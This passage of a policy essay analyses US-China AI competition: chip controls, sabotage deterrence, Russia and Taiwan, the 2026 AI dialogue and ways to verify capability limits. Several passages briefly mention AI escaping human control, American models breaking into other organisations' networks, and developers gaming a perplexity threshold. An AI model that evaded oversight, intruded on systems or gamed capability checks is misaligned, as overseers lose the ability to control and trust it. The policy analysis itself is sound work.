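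Stopping chip smuggling would affect China more than terrorists. The middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 equals 70% of the 200,000 AI chips that an American official said Huawei could make in 2025, so losing that supply would do real damage to Chinese AI. A terrorist group would need only a handful of chips to run a stolen or open-weight model, and inspectors could easily miss them.

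This creates a problem for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", so by their own reasoning, very successful chip controls would give China a motive for sabotage. In the earlier example, a state attacked whenever it saw more than a 10% chance that its rival's project was dangerous. If a chip ban widened the American lead and so raised China's estimate from 8% to 15%, China would attack.

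The controls could also make China less willing to help the United States against terrorists. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, wants the two countries to keep the most dangerous AI from non-state actors without constraining each other's development, and warns against "comprehensive technology denial". China has less reason to guard its own chips if it sees the whole system as a way to hold it back.

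Since a balance of power doesn't require equality, Washington could in principle sell China enough chips to prevent panic but not enough for it to catch up. Nobody knows how many chips that would be, though, and Beijing would have good reason to exaggerate its alarm.

Strong security for model weights raises the same difficulty. If China keeps up partly by copying American models, better security will leave it further behind. At the rate of progress METR measured, a six-month lead lets the leader's AI handle software tasks three times as long as its rival's AI can. If the lead grew to a year, those tasks would be ten times as long.

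Companies can't easily stop North Korean hackers without also making it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model or confirm that a project is harmless. A government that strengthened security this much would have to offer its rival another way to check.

The plan to leave data centres exposed has the opposite effect, since weaknesses that reassure a rival can also help criminals. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the Perry World House collection, points out that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters attacks and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. Companies could reduce this trade-off by guarding the weights closely but leaving the power supply and cooling exposed, although a terrorist could attack the power supply too.

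### Would each side arm its allies?

A power that wants to keep up with its rival can strengthen itself or its allies. During the 1950s the United States did both, and it placed nuclear weapons in allied European countries. Nuti notes that members of Congress who inspected the bases in 1960 found American control over some of the weapons dangerously weak. The Soviet Union helped China with its nuclear programme until 1959, and within a decade the two countries were fighting on their border.

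American defence experts now openly discuss whether allies should have their own nuclear weapons, which was a marginal idea in 2016, according to Chevreuil's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The temptation to arm allies is greater with AI because sharing it also makes money. The superpowers competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while they cooperated on nonproliferation, according to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*. But they could sell reactors without selling weapons, whereas the most useful AI models can also be the most dangerous.

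Protection could be an alternative to sharing. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that many countries could do without nuclear weapons if they were certain that their superpower would defend them. The United States could similarly offer to protect Japan or Poland from AI-enabled attacks if they gave up building the most advanced systems. Protection might satisfy their armed forces, but it wouldn't give these countries the economic benefits of AI, and the sudden cut-off of June 2026 made American promises of access harder to believe.

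Sharing could still help the balance by reassuring China. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China might do this, if China expected the other members to restrain the United States. Those members would need real control over the project to do so. Spreading the project across several countries would also make it harder to sabotage.

### Russia can attack what it can't match

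Nonproliferation can limit who builds advanced AI, but it does much less to limit who can attack it. Russia, for example, has little frontier AI but more than 4,000 nuclear warheads and very capable hackers, who broke into several American government departments in the SolarWinds operation discovered in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state should expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project is too dangerous, and Russia could easily be such a rival.

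This could make deterrence stronger. Delaney's guesses imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage. If Russia had an independent 20% chance of seriously sabotaging the same project, the chance of sabotage by at least one of them would be about 54%. In the earlier example, where a state stood to gain 10 from success and lose 10 from failure, rivals needed just over a 50% chance of stopping the project to deter it. If any serious sabotage would stop the project, China alone would not deter that state, but China and Russia together might.

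The risk of mistakes would rise too. If each country had a 5% chance per year of attacking a harmless project, adding Russia would nearly double the risk, to about 10%. American officials might also blame China for a Russian attack.

Russia would be hard to deter from attacking American AI because it has so little AI that the United States could attack in return. Mueller compares such an exchange to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The United States would have to threaten something else Russia values, and escalation is most dangerous when a dispute spreads beyond AI.

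A deal between the United States and China might not solve this. If they agreed to develop superintelligence together, Russia would face two countries that could soon dominate it. China might not always want to restrain Russia, since Sukin and Mukherjee warn in *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* that cooperation among Russia, China and North Korea already raises the risk of coordinated nuclear coercion. The Nonproliferation Treaty survived without France and China until 1992, but neither country had reason to fear that the treaty would let the superpowers overcome its nuclear deterrent. An AI agreement would probably have to give Russia some access to inspections, even though Russia has little AI to inspect.

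### Losing Taiwan could overturn the balance

Taiwan matters to the balance of power because of its chip factories. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many analysts saw at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion within ten years. They fear an invasion would cut the West off from new chips, reverse its advantage in AI, and perhaps leave China as the single dominant power.

A reversal would take time, because American companies would keep the chips they already had. If the United States got no new chips, China would close the fivefold gap of May 2025 in a little over two years by doubling its computing power every year, or in about six years by increasing it 30% a year. China would also lose the Taiwanese-made chips it now buys or smuggles, and the war might disrupt its own factories.

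Chip bans may make such a war slightly more attractive. Chinese companies that depend on chips from Taiwan would suffer if the factories there stopped working, but the bans reduce how many chips they can buy and so how much they would lose. If China feared an American strategic monopoly, it might even see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow American AI without attacking the United States directly.

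Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to subsidise domestic chip factories, which would protect the balance of power if Taiwan fell. But nonproliferation depends on having few suppliers, and if many governments built such factories, more of them could make chips without American permission. New TSMC factories in Arizona are less of a problem, because they move production to a safer place without creating another independent supplier. They could also make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan.

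### How the main measures affect both strategies

Of the measures below, chip tracking is the most likely to help both strategies, provided that China and the United States can both use the information.

| Measure | Effect on nonproliferation | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export bans | Help against states that need many chips, but do little against small groups | Harm it if they widen the American lead enough to alarm China; matter less if they cover only third states |
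| Chip tracking | Helps, because it shows when chips have gone missing | Helps if each power can check the other's chips; harms if one can switch off the other's |
| Secure weights | Help, because thieves can't pass on what they can't steal | Often harm it, because the trailing power can copy less and see less |
| Open release | Harms, because nobody can recall a published model | Helps the trailing power keep up, except with models that the leader keeps private |
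| Sharing with allies | Harms, because it adds holders and places to steal from; less so if allies get only a monitored service | Could help if allies restrain the leader, but may lead the rival to arm its own allies |
| Leaving data centres vulnerable | Harms somewhat, because criminals and terrorists can use the same weaknesses | Helps if rivals need to stop a sudden leap; harms if it tempts them to attack a harmless project |

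## Could threats give way to agreement between the United States and China?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will push the leading powers towards an agreement in which each can check that the others comply. The United States and China began regular talks about AI in 2026, but mainly because they were worried about criminals and accidents, and neither has agreed to limit the AI it builds.

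### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The AI talks at the Beijing summit in May were about nonproliferation. The two delegations discussed a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier, and officials feared what such groups could do with it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI.

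Loss of control had come up in unofficial talks a few weeks before. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing, where they proposed using the methods of intelligence agencies to spot early signs that an AI was escaping human control. They left convinced that there was a basis for official dialogue on the subject. Unofficial meetings between American and Soviet scientists helped prepare the ground for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

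In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", so the American name for the talks is the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the official list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, instead includes an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The American name is misleading. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing AI vastly better than humans.

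China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had already taken place that month as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

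In November the presidents met again in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope of the agreement unclear, because he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would break the first rule but not the second.

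China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. If the agreement holds, it goes further than President Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But human involvement is a weak safeguard when AI supplies the evidence. In spring 2026, people ordered the boarding of the Chinese ship because they believed an AI's mistake, although people also called it off.

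### What did Trump rule out?

Trump opposes slowing down AI development. After the September summit he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to an Al Jazeera report, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also didn't want to combine American and Chinese work on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Trump's position on regulation is less certain, because news agencies reported different wording from his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for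 safety cooperation* (2026) also interpreted his speech as rejecting global rules.

The "globalist" version fits what Trump's administration had said before. In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A deal between the two governments, with no international body in charge, could avoid that objection, but it would still have to overcome Trump's dislike of restraints on AI.

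### Confidence-building or arms control?

Nothing the two governments announced in 2026 limits AI capabilities or lets either side check on the other. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) therefore argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are not arms control. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so an accident is less likely to lead to conflict.

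The Cold War provides several models. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other.

The 1971 agreement specified what each side had to report. By contrast, it isn't clear which AI incidents would justify using the new channel or what one government would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A useful first definition might cover any AI that breaks into a foreign network without orders, since American models have already broken into other organisations' systems. Without a definition, a government could stay silent about an embarrassing accident and claim to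 have kept its word.

A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. An AI accident could leave less time to respond than the balloon did, and Beijing might again want to decide on its position before talking.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the channel could reduce the risk that a government mistakes an accident for sabotage. But neither government would learn from it which projects the other considers intolerable. An escalation ladder requires both sides to know this, and they haven't announced any talks on the subject.

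Bessent expects the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both governments measured dangerous abilities in the same way, they would find it easier to agree on limits later.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws on the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue that the United States and China should move rapidly to détente through AI arms control. The Cold War record is encouraging because agreements did follow the worst crisis, but they came slowly. Nine years passed between the hotline linking Washington and Moscow and the first limits on missiles. AI is improving too quickly for Washington and Beijing to wait that long.

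### The case against talks

American opinion on the talks doesn't divide neatly by party. In interviews with Semafor after the Beijing summit, Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue, and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted as a partner and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

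The risk of theft is a stronger objection to inspections than to a hotline, which needn't reveal any technology. Sharing test methods is somewhere in between. A rival would learn from a test of hacking ability what American experts worry about, but it would learn much less than it would from the model itself.

A second worry is that talks look like progress while both countries keep racing. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but announced no agreement. Talks are also easy to break off. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The new AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it too.

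The American lead in AI may be the hardest obstacle to an agreement. Trump sees it as a reason not to cooperate, while Bessent thinks it is why China wants to talk. If both are right, the same lead that makes China interested in an agreement makes the United States less willing to sign one. A narrower lead could make the United States more willing, but it might also make China hope to win.

Restraint could still be worthwhile despite these objections. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Each government would still need to know whether the other was holding back, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

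### Why inspections are hard to accept

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose theory of superpower collusion explains much of the nuclear regime, argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may help the other side in a war. Sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough and safe enough.

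Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state gains 10 from a mutual limit compared with racing. A state that cheats gains a further 30 if nobody notices and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors then need at least a 75% chance of catching a cheat to make cheating unattractive. If inspections that thorough expose secrets worth 12, each state would rather race. If better methods reduce that loss to 6, both gain from the deal without having to trust each other more.

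Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three cases: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The difficulty is clearest in Iraq, where United Nations inspectors wanted access to the security services that were hiding evidence of banned weapons, but those services also protected Saddam Hussein. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the services.

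The Cold War superpowers did better when they limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos. Later agreements allowed closer inspections that still protected some secrets. Under the New START treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

AI inspections could expose how to attack a data centre, including where its power and cooling equipment are, and how to build better AI. The first leak would do less harm and might even help deterrence, because under MAIM rivals are supposed to be able to disable each other's projects. But a rival that learned a training method twice as efficient as its own could get twice as much training from the same chips, and neither side could undo the leak.

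### How could a limit be checked?

A government would first have to declare its large data centres and know what its own companies were doing in them. The United States isn't ready to do this. Ferguson puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing office, at just $10 million. Trump signed an order in June asking some companies to submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release, but they are free to refuse. Washington could hardly assure Beijing that no American company was attempting an intelligence recursion if it had no right to inspect their work.

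Both governments would then have to account for their chips, and even small errors would matter. If a country had five million advanced chips and inspectors could trace 99% of them, the 50,000 left untraced would match what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years. Accounting would be harder for China, because its companies would have to admit to owning smuggled chips. An amnesty might persuade them to do so, though American prosecutors would dislike it.

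Next, inspectors would need to find out what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs without giving away the model in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It would work roughly like this:

1. At intervals during training, each chip records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint identifies the weights but doesn't reveal them.
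2. The developer keeps a full log of the training, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. A computer that both sides trust reruns random parts of the log and tells the inspectors only whether the results match the fingerprints.

If a log were divided into 10,000 parts and a developer had falsified 5% of them, rerunning 60 parts would have about a 95% chance of exposing the falsification. This would take 0.6% of the computing used in the original run.

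The trusted computer is the weak point, because each government would fear that the other had tampered with it. A single hidden flaw could leak the model or conceal a violation. The method also works better for monitoring training than for detecting recursion. To detect a recursion, inspectors would have to distinguish AIs doing AI research from, say, an AI helping a bank's programmers, and the records that would show the difference are full of customers' private information.

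States could verify an agreement by combining several checks, none of which has to be very intrusive. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually use six largely independent methods. These include security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes that protect whistle-blowers. If each method caught only a third of violations and their failures were unrelated, the six together would catch about 91%. But engineers haven't yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools, so a treaty signed today would have to rely more on people and conventional intelligence gathering.

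Finally, the two powers could install joint off-switches. Chips in the declared data centres would need periodic authorisation from both governments and would stop if either refused. A government that suspected cheating could then halt a project without attacking it. But it could also stop a harmless project during an unrelated quarrel, or just before a war. Limiting the switches to chips that do AI research would protect hospitals and banks, but the switches would then work only if developers couldn't move their research to the exempt chips.

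### What should a limit measure?

A treaty also needs a numerical threshold for when an AI is too capable. American companies began to argue about this publicly in late 2026. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

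They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model predicts a passage of N words one at a time and gives the actual words probabilities of p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N). For example, if it gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means that on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

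One advantage of perplexity is that inspectors could measure it without seeing a model's weights or learning how the developer had trained it. They could test the model in the developer's building, on text it had never seen, and leave with a single number.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. An earlier experiment supports this. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did. Those models were far worse than people at most work, so predicting words better than people do is weak evidence that an AI could run a laboratory or a cyberattack.

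Kaplan also warned that the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer could train a model to predict ordinary text badly while keeping its other skills. His third objection is that a limit would push laboratories close to it towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at programming without improving its predictions, so models would become more dangerous while their scores stayed the same.

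These are serious objections to using perplexity as the only measure, but not to capability limits in general. Tests of specific dangerous skills, such as autonomous research, would more directly measure what rivals fear, though developers can game those too. Compliance with a compute limit is harder to fake, but the limit constrains capabilities less as training methods improve. An agreement would probably need several measures.

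It would also need China, because Chinese developers could soon overtake American laboratories if a limit bound only the Americans.

### Three places an agreement might lead

| Proposal | What states could build | What would be hardest to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | AI below a fixed limit | Secret research into more efficient training |
| Slow, supervised recursion | Superintelligence, in stages | Whether one power copies the latest stage and speeds up alone |
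| Shared programme | Superintelligence, in a joint project | Whether one power also has a secret project |

A ban could be temporary. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. MIRI's much more detailed draft agreement would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

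Sixteen H100s running at a typical 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to reach the training limit, while 16,000 would need less than two days. Inspectors could therefore ignore the smallest groups of chips for the time being. But if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a permitted run in four years could match one that uses 64 times as much compute today. This is why MIRI would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, although inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a data centre.

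Hendrycks and colleagues would eventually accept an attempt to reach superintelligence through an intelligence recursion, if it took place in a controlled setting, with long preparation and outside oversight, and without a race that makes governments accept high risks. A supervised recursion might begin with 100 copies of an AI working at ten times human speed, equivalent to 1,000 researchers rather than the million in their example of a fast recursion. The American and Chinese governments would both examine the results before allowing the next stage.

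Each stage would make cheating more tempting. A power that copied the latest model could run it on all its chips and gain a large lead before its rival caught up. Early stages would be fairly safe to share because neither side could do much with the results. Near the end, even a few weeks of undetected work might be decisive, so inspections would have to improve as the AI became more capable.

A shared programme would reduce each side's fear that the other was about to win, since both would have the same AI, but it would also require the most trust. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out that the United States wouldn't even share milking machines. Xi could object today that it won't share Nvidia's best chips, and Trump has said he would rather not integrate.

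All three arrangements would still need some penalty for cheating. A country that discovered its rival had broken a treaty would have to choose between sanctions, racing and sabotage, so the threat of sabotage would probably remain in the background. An agreement would give both governments more warning, better evidence and a chance to use an off-switch to stop a project before anyone considered attacking it.
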